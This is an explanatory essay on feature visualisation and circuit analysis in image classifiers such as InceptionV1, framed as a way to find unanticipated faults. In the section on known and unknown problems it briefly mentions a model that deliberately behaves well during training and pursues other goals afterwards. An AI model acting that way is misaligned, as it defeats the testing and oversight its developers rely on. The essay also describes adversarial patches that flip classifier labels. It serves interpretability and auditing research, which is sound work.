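# Feature visualisation, circuits and the search for unanticipated structure in vision networks

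## Vision networks and the problem of not knowing what to look for

Feature visualisation and circuit analysis are two methods for studying the inside of a neural network. In feature visualisation, a computer alters an image step by step until a chosen part of the network responds strongly to it, and the finished image suggests what that part detects. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) named this one of two main threads of research in the field, alongside attribution, which traces an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it. Circuit analysis uses the numbers that connect the parts of a network to try to work out how some parts compute their responses from those of others.

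Researchers developed both methods largely on image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "fireboat" or "grey whale". Engineers build the training process but don't write the network's inner workings, so nobody starts with a list of what the finished network contains. Some of what it contains may be faulty in ways nobody has thought to check.

### How an image classifier works

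InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the network examined in most of the early circuit studies, classifies photographs. It takes each photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total. It passes these through a series of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another, and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each label it can give.

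Inside a layer the work happens in small windows. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, give the dimensions of InceptionV1: the first layer has 64 channels and a window of 7 by 7 pixels. Each channel is a detector with its own weights, one for every pixel and colour in the window, so 147 of them. To compute the channel's output for one patch of the image, the computer multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last operation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. For channel $k$ at position $(x, y)$:

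$$a_k(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{i,j,c} w_k(i,j,c)\, h_c(x+i,\, y+j)\Big)$$

Here $h_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below (in the first layer, a colour), $w_k$ holds the weights, $b_k$ is the constant, and the result $a_k$ is the activation. A strong input raises the activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. The window then moves along, two pixels at a time in the first layer, and the network applies the same weights again. This is the "convolution" in "convolutional network", and it lets a channel that detects a vertical edge detect it anywhere in the picture. Researchers often call the whole channel a "neuron".

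Later layers do the same to the output of the layer below. Max-pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halve the grid's height and width. Each neuron's receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect it, therefore grows with depth. The published window sizes imply that it is 7 pixels across in the first layer, 19 after the next 3-by-3 convolution, and 59 for the widest filters a stage later. A neuron with a 7-pixel receptive field can respond to an edge or a patch of colour, but hardly to a dog's head.

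At mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, the network represents an image as a 14 by 14 grid of positions with 512 channels. The 512 activations at one position form an activation vector, and later layers must compute everything about that patch of the image from this vector and its neighbours.

InceptionV1 gets its name from its nine "inception modules". Each runs windows of several sizes (1 by 1, 3 by 3, 5 by 5) side by side, plus a pooling branch, and joins the results into one layer. The network is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with weights. The figures in the paper add up to just under seven million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

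InceptionV1 learned its weights by training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, divided into 1,000 classes. For each batch of pictures, the training program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes it. The wiring stays fixed. Nobody specifies that a channel should detect fur or wheels. Channels that do so appear because they help to get the labels right, and channels that do something nobody would have wanted appear for the same reason.

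### What accuracy leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier on held-out images, which are labelled images not used in training. In the 2014 ImageNet competition, an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the five that the classifier scored highest. Szegedy and colleagues won with an error of 6.67 per cent, using seven networks and 144 crops of each image. A single network using one crop per image had an error of 10.07 per cent.

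A figure like that measures mistakes on one collection of pictures. It doesn't show how the network reached its correct answers, and a network can reach them by a method that fails on other pictures. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found a good example in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through InceptionV1, took one activation vector from each, and arranged the vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together. They used feature visualisation to draw an image for each cell of the map, then compared the cells that favoured one label with the cells that favoured another.

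Researchers comparing the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark" noticed an image on the shark side that resembled the stitching on a baseball. Apparently one detector responded both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to great white shark. With a bigger ball, it changed to baseball. A comparison of snorkels with scuba divers showed a similar overlap between air tanks and steam locomotives. They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, and the patches changed the label to the intended one in about two images out of five.

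Hardly anyone photographs a whale next to a baseball, so this flaw barely lowers the network's accuracy on held-out ImageNet pictures. Those pictures come from the same sources as the training pictures and share their gaps. A larger test set helps only with the situations that somebody decides to include, and no test set can include them all. Each input consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible brightness levels each, so there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible inputs.

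The baseball example is limited evidence. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, warned that many class comparisons yield no such patch, and noted that patches optimised by computer fool classifiers far more reliably. The example does show that a network with respectable accuracy can still make silly mistakes that someone could exploit.

### Known and unknown safety problems

Confusing sharks with baseballs is harmless, but the same sort of fault could matter in more important systems. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, issued its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. It offered up to $1 million over two years. Chris Olah, who had led the interpretability team at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, wrote the section on interpretability, which Bergal and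 Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*.

Olah sorted safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can easily anticipate a known problem before they release a model, or easily observe it in the model's behaviour. Testing catches it, and there is reasonable hope that human feedback in training will fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for and that nobody would obviously give feedback against. Olah concedes that the line between the two is blurry. Developers may anticipate a problem, train against it and see good behaviour in every test, yet still not know whether the model will behave well in circumstances unlike its training. The extreme case is a model that deliberately behaves well during training and pursues other goals afterwards.

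He compared auditing a neural network to reviewing ordinary software. Programmers test their code, but they also read it, which catches many problems that their tests don't cover. A neural network's weights are a little like the machine instructions of a program whose source code nobody has. If researchers could translate them back into something readable, auditors could review a network as programmers review code. In the note, he therefore called for methods that can discover "unknown and unanticipated algorithms" without assuming beforehand what a network computes.

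In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the reason was that tests cover only cases that are in the dataset or that someone explicitly thought of. They don't cover the "unknown unknowns", such as systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

The argument under all this is short enough to set out in steps:

1. A test settles only the question that its designer had in mind.
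2. If nobody has imagined a fault, nobody has designed a test for it.
3. To find such a fault other than by luck, inspectors need an instrument whose output can contain something they did not specify.

Luck often helps in practice. An engineer who looks through misclassified photographs to see why a score dropped may spot a pattern unrelated to the score. But by then she is browsing rather than testing, and browsing already meets the condition in step 3. The argument therefore supports an open-minded look at the network's outputs as much as it supports methods that examine its internals. The case for looking inside needs a further claim, that a fault leaves traces in the weights and activations even when nobody has supplied the input that triggers it. The baseball example modestly supports this claim. Carter and colleagues made a map from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the detector's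 double role was visible on it before any of them had thought of pasting a ball onto a whale.

More seriously, "can contain" is a weak condition. An instrument that can display a fault may still miss it, bury it among thousands of harmless details, or display it to someone who does not recognise it. The three steps don't establish how often an inspector using a given instrument will succeed, which is an empirical question. Some researchers have tried to shrink the problem by listing every feature in a network, and others have measured it by planting faults and having colleagues look for them. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if full understanding proves out of reach, interpretability might still catch problems "with some probability", with no guarantee of catching every problem of even one type.

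Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the note in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He agreed that early warning is valuable and called it the simplest case for interpretability research. But he doubted that most neurons would have simple explanations. He suspected that many would be messes of unfamiliar concepts, which a person can grasp only one aspect at a time. If he is right, a tool could fully display a fault in a network and the person inspecting it could still fail to understand it.

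### From hypothesis to exploration

Inspection methods differ in how much the user has to specify beforehand. In hypothesis-driven inspection, the user names a property and tests the network for it. To use a linear probe, for example, a researcher picks a property such as "contains stripes", collects pictures with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using a layer's activations. The result may be surprising, but it can only be about stripes. In open-ended exploration, the user examines the network's parts without first naming what to find. Someone who runs feature visualisation on channel 447 of mixed4c, for instance, chooses only the channel, and the network's weights determine whether the resulting image shows a car or a fishing net.

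Most tools fall between these two extremes. With a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that influenced an output, the user chooses the picture and the output but not the region. Even the activation atlas limits what the user can find, because it shows only activations that occur in the sampled pictures. Each cell shows an average, so a badly chosen grid size can hide a feature altogether.

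The American statistician John Tukey made the general case for exploring data in *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977). He compared exploration to detective work and formal testing to a trial, because someone has to find the evidence before a court can weigh it. He was especially fond of graphs, which can make an analyst notice something she never expected, as summary statistics seldom do. He did not want exploration to replace testing. A pattern found by searching needs a separate check before an analyst believes it, since anyone who searches long enough will find patterns in noise.

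The activation atlas work followed roughly this sequence. The map suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale might push the network's classification towards "shark", and the thousand-image trial then tested the idea, with patches of random noise for comparison. Carter and colleagues add that a more systematic search would probably be a better way to find more such patches. That seems right, because once somebody has noticed that these patches exist, people know what to look for.

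### The microscope comparison

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give an older example in *Zoom In*. They write that microscopes languished for around fifty years before catching on as scientific instruments. The turning point was *Micrographia*, Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century book of drawings of things he had seen through a microscope, including the first picture of a cell. There was no theory of cells for Hooke to test. He looked closely at small things and drew what was there, and cells eventually became a new object of study in biology.

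"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" draws two lessons from the discovery of cells under the microscope. Looking at a finer scale can change what a science studies, as well as how precisely it measures. A qualitative result, such as a drawing with no statistics, can also be a discovery. The paper was responding to a worry among colleagues that pictures of neurons did not look like proper science.

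The comparison is good on both points, but the paper that makes it also gives some reason to doubt it. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, since seeing cells had not shown him where they came from.

A microscopist can see where one cell stops and the next begins because each has a wall or membrane around it, but the natural unit of a neural network is less clear. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such polysemantic neurons a major challenge, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Cell biology is also useful because cells are built alike across species. The corresponding claim about networks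 is that the same features and circuits form in different models. In 2020 the evidence for this claim was mainly a couple of low-level features that recurred in several architectures, and Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal.

A microscope forms an image from light coming from the specimen, whereas an optimisation process creates a feature visualisation to activate one neuron strongly. Researchers choose the constraints on that process, partly to make the result legible, so some of what a viewer sees comes from those choices.

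For an auditor, though, the largest difference from Hooke's work is its purpose. Someone deciding whether a network is safe to use needs to know what the inspection may have missed, and even a long list of interesting finds does not show that. Hooke only had to find something, so the cell would still have been a discovery if he had overlooked half of what was on the slide.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. He wrote that the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in one medium-sized language model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

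## Feature visualisation: making images that activate part of a network

Feature visualisation uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the picture instead of the network's weights. A computer works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each number in the picture, how fast the activation would change as that number increases. The list of these rates is called the gradient.

### The algorithm

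The program starts with an image of random noise and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the objective, which is whatever quantity the researcher wants to increase.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value a little way in the direction that raises the objective.

If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $f$ is the objective and $\eta$ is a small step size, then

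$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x f(x_t)$$

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 rounds.

The simplest objective is the activation of one channel at one position, $a_k(x,y)$. Summing $a_k(x,y)$ over all positions gives the channel objective, which fills the whole image with whatever the channel detects. A third option is to sum the squares of all the activations in a layer, which strengthens anything the layer already responds to. To get a picture of an output class such as "grey whale", researchers usually maximise the logit, the raw score for that class. They could maximise the class probability instead, but the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, and the pictures come out worse. (That is the standard explanation. It may just be harder to optimise through the function that turns scores into probabilities.)

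Researchers can also look for the image that lowers a neuron's activation most, measured before the ReLU turns negative values into zero. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of channel 484 in InceptionV1's mixed4d layer. Wheels activate it most strongly, but the image that drives it furthest below zero seems to have eyes, which would be hard to predict from its response to wheels.

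The method dates from 2009. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied it to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels across. They kept the overall size of the image constant, since otherwise the program could raise the activation just by turning up the contrast:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f(x)$$

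They had considered using the training images that activated a neuron most, but they didn't know how many to keep or how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by eye which part of an image caused the response. When they ran the optimisation from nine random starting images, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a neuron three layers up could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed the patterns back into the network and found that each mainly activated the neuron it was optimised for.

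*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to convolutional networks, and DeepDream made it famous two years later. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from noise and optimised the image for labels such as "banana". This worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They also started from ordinary photographs and maximised the activation of whole layers, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike with every round.

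By 2017 the technique was good enough for Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to publish a picture for every channel of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* shows edges in the earliest layers, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects in successively higher layers.

### A neuron with two pixels

A tiny example shows why anyone would synthesise an image when a million real ones are available. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, measured from mid-grey so that a negative value means dark. A neuron computes

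$$a = 2x_1 - x_2$$

and the image must have length 1, so $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. With a step size of 0.5, and with the image scaled back to length 1 after each step, the program proceeds like this:

| Round | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.98, 0.18) | 1.78 |
| 2 | (0.99, −0.16) | 2.13 |
| 3 | (0.95, −0.31) | 2.21 |
| Limit | (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 |

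The limit is the gradient itself, shrunk to length 1. For a neuron this simple, the best image is a picture of its weights.

Now suppose that in every image in the dataset the two pixels are equally bright. The best dataset example is then (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of only 0.71. Brightening the second pixel lowers the activation, but the pixel is bright in this example because it always matches the first. Someone who saw only the example would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to two bright pixels. *Learned Features* gives a similar example, in which the photographs that activate a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball. A researcher can't tell from them whether the channel detects the dog, the ball or both. An optimised image can distinguish these cases, because optimisation doesn't favour adding a ball unless it raises the activation.

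A network sometimes uses things that appear alongside an object as evidence for the object's label. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network's training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The dataset example is still correct. As long as both pixels are always equal, the neuron's activation equals their brightness, so it works as a brightness detector. The optimised image (0.89, −0.45) shows how the neuron would respond to an input that never occurs in the data, which helps in finding faults that ordinary pictures don't trigger. But most images that never occur in the data are meaningless, and the program can produce those too.

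### Noise and how to suppress it

On a network like InceptionV1, the plain algorithm produces mostly high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that alternate rapidly from one pixel to the next, and the neuron responds to it strongly. If the algorithm runs for long enough, some of what the neuron detects in photographs tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates. These noise patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

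*Feature Visualization* states that nobody fully understands where these patterns come from, but the network's construction is partly responsible. InceptionV1's first layer uses a window that is 7 pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so along a row it covers pixels alternately four times and three times. In two dimensions it covers a pixel 16, 12 or 9 times, depending on the pixel's position, so the gradient tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours. Each round of optimisation therefore adds a faint checkerboard to the image.

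The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $R$ for images that look unnatural, with a number $\lambda$ to set its strength:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The optimisation can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after each round has a similar effect. Both methods remove real edges along with the noise, since an edge is also a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, does a little better.

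With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so the image has to activate the neuron in all these versions. A pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer activates the neuron once it moves by one pixel, while a dog's ear still does. *Feature Visualization* used only small changes, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in scale of up to 5 per cent.

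Learned priors constrain the image much more strongly. A researcher trains a second network, a generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. A program then searches for a list whose picture activates the chosen part of the classifier, so the result is always a picture the generator can produce. This method gives the most photographic results, but if a picture shows a whisker, it is unclear whether the whisker came from the classifier or the generator.

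The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to have the program adjust an image's Fourier components instead of its pixels. Fourier components are waves of light and dark that add up to the image, with slow waves for broad areas and fast waves for fine detail. Slow waves are much stronger in photographs, so the program first rescales the waves to give every frequency equal energy in ordinary images. A step of a given size then changes broad shapes far more than fine detail. The program treats colours similarly, because a pixel's red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together.

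Mathematicians call this preconditioning. Unlike a penalty, it changes only the route the program takes, not the location of the objective's peaks. In the two-pixel example, the slow wave is the average of the pixels and the fast wave is their difference. If changes in the difference were slowed down, the program would take longer to reach (0.89, −0.45), but it would still get there. The objective for a real neuron has many peaks, however, and the route determines which one the program reaches. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it towards tidier peaks.

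### What a strong prior hides

All these remedies are priors, assumptions about what an image should look like, and a prior can bring back the mistake that optimisation was meant to remove. For the two-pixel neuron, a preference for smooth images can be expressed by penalising the squared difference between the pixels, $R = (x_1 - x_2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best image moves from (0.89, −0.45) to about (0.95, 0.32). The second pixel is now bright, although brightening it still lowers the activation. With $\lambda = 10$, the best image is about (0.74, 0.67), close to the best dataset example.

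The strength of the prior matters to anyone looking for unknown unknowns. A strong prior gives natural, readable pictures but tends to exclude whatever its designer did not anticipate or its training photographs did not include, while a weak prior leaves room for unexpected responses but may make them hard to see among the noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that images made with their own method may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to show a network's spurious features. No prior strength is right for every purpose, so it would be sensible to inspect a suspicious neuron at several.

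### Several images for one neuron

Even with a perfectly chosen prior, one image shows only one way to activate a neuron. For example, the optimised image for channel 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer would probably say that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads.

*Feature Visualization* tests such guesses by optimising several images at once and rewarding them for being different. To compare images, the program first computes a Gram matrix for each, which records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places. For image $a$ and channels $i$ and $j$,

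$$G^{(a)}_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h^{(a)}_i(x,y)\, h^{(a)}_j(x,y)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of channel $i$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix describes the mixture of textures in the image and ignores their arrangement. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these matrices, added up over all pairs of images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)}) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)})\|\;\|\operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})\|}$$

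Here "vec" means writing the matrix out as one long list. Each fraction equals 1 when two images contain the same mixture of textures and is smaller when they don't. The program maximises the activations and the diversity term together.

For channel 143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The channel evidently responds to fur, and the eyes were incidental. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

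The images for channel 55 of mixed4e were stranger, showing cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later used this polysemantic neuron to illustrate the difficulty of reading circuits. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that, as far as anyone can tell, these subjects have no hidden property in common. Such a property might have been an arrangement of round shapes that headlights share with eyes.

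A single image of this channel might well have shown only an animal's face, leading an inspector to label the channel "cats". The diversity term makes that mistake less likely, but the inspector still has to choose how many images to make, and four images can't show all the meanings of a neuron that has six. Because the term pushes the images to differ, it can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it doesn't always separate a neuron's meanings where a person would. For example, another neuron responds to many kinds of ball, but its images don't neatly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Dataset examples are better for telling such meanings apart, and they can also include pictures that activate a neuron only moderately, which the optimisation never produces.

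Channel 55 raises the question of whether single neurons are the right thing to visualise. A layer's activations form a vector, so a researcher can also optimise an image for a combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for instance, gives a black and white mosaic. Randomly chosen directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. One explanation for these findings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In 2017, nobody had a good way to choose among the endless possible directions.

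### Activation atlases

The activation atlas, the method that exposed the confusion between baseballs and sharks, lets real photographs choose the directions. Carter and colleagues took each vector for their map from one random position in a photograph, avoiding the edges, and used UMAP, an algorithm for flattening data with hundreds of dimensions, to lay the vectors out. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and optimised an image for the average. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the objective for a target direction $v$ and an activation vector $h$ as

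$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

With $n = 0$, this measures how far $h$ extends in the direction $v$. A larger $n$ puts more weight on the angle between them, so aligning $h$ with $v$ matters more relative to making $h$ longer.

The researchers also give each cell a class label. They multiply the cell's activations by the gradient of each class's logit, which estimates how much those activations push the network towards each class. These labels show how the network combines evidence for a class. In mixed4d, the evidence for "fireboat" consists of windows, cranes and water, though windows alone are stronger evidence for "streetcar".

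Besides the baseball stitching and the overlap between air tanks and steam locomotives, the researchers found a third oddity when they compared the classes "frying pan" and "wok". Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of the comparison.

Anyone might have guessed the noodle result, because people photograph noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, and the researchers suspect that the training set reflects this. Pasting noodles onto a frying pan also had a weaker effect. The locomotive and the baseball are much better evidence for the value of exploration, because it is hard to imagine anyone including them in a list of tests. When the researchers chose the most effective size and the best corner of the picture for their patches, the success rate rose to about one image in two.

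An atlas covers only the sampled photographs, so it is poorly suited to predicting what a new combination of features will do. It is also hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks, so atlases are of little help to a developer who wants to know what changed after retraining a model.

### The objection that researchers tuned the pictures

The pictures in these studies look meaningful partly because researchers kept adjusting their methods to make them look that way. A program adjusts pixels to raise an activation, and the researchers adjust the program until they judge by eye that the pictures are intelligible. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, objects that this is like trying one statistical analysis after another until a result comes out significant. If researchers kept methods because they produced intelligible pictures, the pictures'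 intelligibility can't confirm that networks have learned human concepts.

Researchers have chosen visualisation methods partly by how the images look. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularisers to produce more recognisable images than earlier methods had. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms for their atlas and dropped them because the images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Removing noise is a more serious concern. Researchers remove high-frequency patterns, assuming that they play no part in classifying real photographs, but according to the project, nobody has conclusively shown this. If a classifier does use such patterns, the clean images leave out part of what it does.

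A decent reply is that researchers chose the settings once and used them for most neurons alike. If the same settings yield fur for one channel and balls for another, the difference has to come from the network's weights. More importantly, researchers can use a picture to make predictions that could prove false. If channel 143 detected dogs' heads, the spoon should not have activated it. If the atlas had been misleading about baseballs, pasting one onto a whale should have had no more effect than pasting a patch of random noise. Such tests are sound however the hypothesis arose, which was also Tukey's view of exploration. A third defence is that preconditioning leaves the peaks of the objective unchanged, but this is weaker because preconditioning may still influence which peak the program finds.

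The reply works for claims that somebody has tested. It is much weaker for the rest of InceptionV1's channels (*Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 in total). It also doesn't establish that ordinary viewers learn anything reliable from the pictures, a question other researchers have examined by experiment. Explainable Intelligent Systems itself defends exploratory work and concludes that a visualisation shows the most intelligible facet of what a neuron does. That is reasonable to want for most purposes, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, because an unanticipated fault could easily belong to one of the less intelligible facets.

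### Vision transformers

By the early 2020s, many of the best image classifiers were vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. At every layer, each patch can use information from all the others, whereas a convolution combines only neighbours. Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 recipe failed on these networks however many random transformations they added. Images optimised for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a transformer had, on average, far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

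Their solution, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO sets every magnitude to its average in ImageNet photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases, $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

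Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. Since the magnitudes can't change, high-frequency noise can't accumulate. The only transformations MACO needs are random crops and added noise.

To measure the improvement, Fel and colleagues made images for a vision transformer's classes and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, between 48 and 84 per cent of the MACO images received the intended label, compared with 25 to 62 per cent of images from the 2017 method. In another experiment, which reveals more about priors, they removed the random crops and the added noise on a related transformer. The class score more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less natural. The images that people find easiest to read are evidently very different from those that activate the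 network most.

Work on transformers continued in 2025. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO again and combines it with a method that finds concepts by breaking activations down into a few main directions. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi apply one optimisation framework to convolutional networks and transformers, including their intermediate layers. They also use it to generate adversarial examples, which are very similar to the images that plain activation maximisation produces.

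Dataset examples need some adaptation too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in a transformer's early layers often respond to only a few patches of an image, and sometimes to just one. Viewers can't tell from the whole photograph what such a feature responds to, so the study displays the most strongly activating patches instead, much as language model researchers display single words.

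*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) went further and replaced maximising the activation with matching the activations of real images. The reference images for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a neuron inside the network are the image patches that activate it most. The program adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. It does this by sorting both sets of activations and penalising the differences between values of equal rank. This removes the repetitive patterns of older methods, because an image with a thousand copies of one eye would produce far more high activations than any photograph does.

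Matching everything in the reference images would also reproduce irrelevant content. For example, images of an animal's face often include grass, which activates many channels. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron under study, so that the grass has little effect on the result.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise. When the methods were applied to one large transformer, that network gave the intended label to 99.8 per cent of VITAL's class images, compared with 44.3 per cent for MACO and 25.3 per cent for the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, identified 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images, 3.9 per cent of MACO's and 64.8 per cent of a set of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

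Some of this success comes from the method itself, since an image that reproduces the features of two dozen whale photographs will probably look like a whale, whatever the network has learned about whales. The method can still expose a fault that the reference images share. When Görgün and colleagues visualised the channels most relevant to "pineapple", they found channels for collections of fruit, which they took as a sign that the network had overfitted to training pictures of pineapples among other fruit. But VITAL has a very strong prior, close to the dataset end of the range. Given the two-pixel neuron and its dataset of equally bright pixels, a method that matched the reference images would return something like (0.71, 0.71), and the picture would not show the neuron's negative response to the second pixel.

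## Circuits: reading computations from the weights

A feature visualisation suggests what activates a neuron, but it doesn't show how the network computes the activation. Two neurons with nearly identical visualisations could work in different ways. The weights specify the computation, and anyone with a copy of the network can look them up, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

First-layer weights are easy to read because each applies to the red, green or blue value of a pixel, so researchers have long printed them as small colour pictures. A weight deeper in the network applies to a channel in the layer below, and it can't be interpreted until someone finds out what that channel detects. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) use feature visualisations to label channels, much as a programmer makes up variable names while reverse-engineering someone else's code.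 As far as they knew, nobody before the circuits project had matched weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. The project was a collaboration based largely at OpenAI, and the online journal Distill published its results as a series of short articles, many of them about a single family of neurons.

### From single weights to grids

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by input channel, output channel, and horizontal and vertical position within the window. Picking one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5. The grid shows where the input feature raises the output neuron's activation and where it lowers it. One neuron in mixed4c has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of their grids and from car-window detectors at the top of theirs, which makes it fairly easy to recognise as a car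 detector.

InceptionV1 complicates this a little. Its 5-by-5 windows come after a bottleneck, a layer with a 1-by-1 window that squeezes many channels into a few to save computation. In mixed3b, for example, 256 channels pass through a bottleneck of 32. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, so researchers skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights together. If $U_{im}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $V_{mk}(x,y)$ is the weight from there to output neuron $k$ at position $(x,y)$, the combined grid is

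$$G_{ik}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{32} U_{im}\, V_{mk}(x,y)$$

Each of these mixed3b neurons therefore has 256 grids of 25 numbers, or 6,400 weights to read.

This multiplication ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. Voss and colleagues use the same shortcut across whole layers and call the results "expanded weights". These are sometimes easier to interpret than the actual weights. Neuron 208 of mixed3b, for instance, takes its strongest inputs from several detectors that compare colour on one side with black and white on the other. The expanded weights from one layer further back show a simpler pattern, a check that there is no colour in the centre.

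Expanded weights can also be badly wrong. Some neurons detect the boundary of an object by a change from fine detail to blur, in either direction. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amount of fine detail on the left and on the right. In simplified form, two detectors in one layer respond to the two directions of change, and a boundary detector in the next layer adds them up:

$$p = \max(0,\, L - R), \qquad q = \max(0,\, R - L), \qquad b = p + q = |L - R|$$

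Without the ReLUs, the sum is $(L - R) + (R - L) = 0$. Someone reading the expanded weights would conclude that fine detail has no effect on the boundary detector, although it is one of the main things the neuron responds to. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in neuron 345 of mixed3b. They suggest checking such cases with gradients, either for particular images or for the image in which one neuron affects the other most.

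Layers that rescale activations matter too, although they don't appear in a weight grid. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a popular conversion of the network to another software library introduced small differences in one such layer, and that these significantly changed the model's behaviour.

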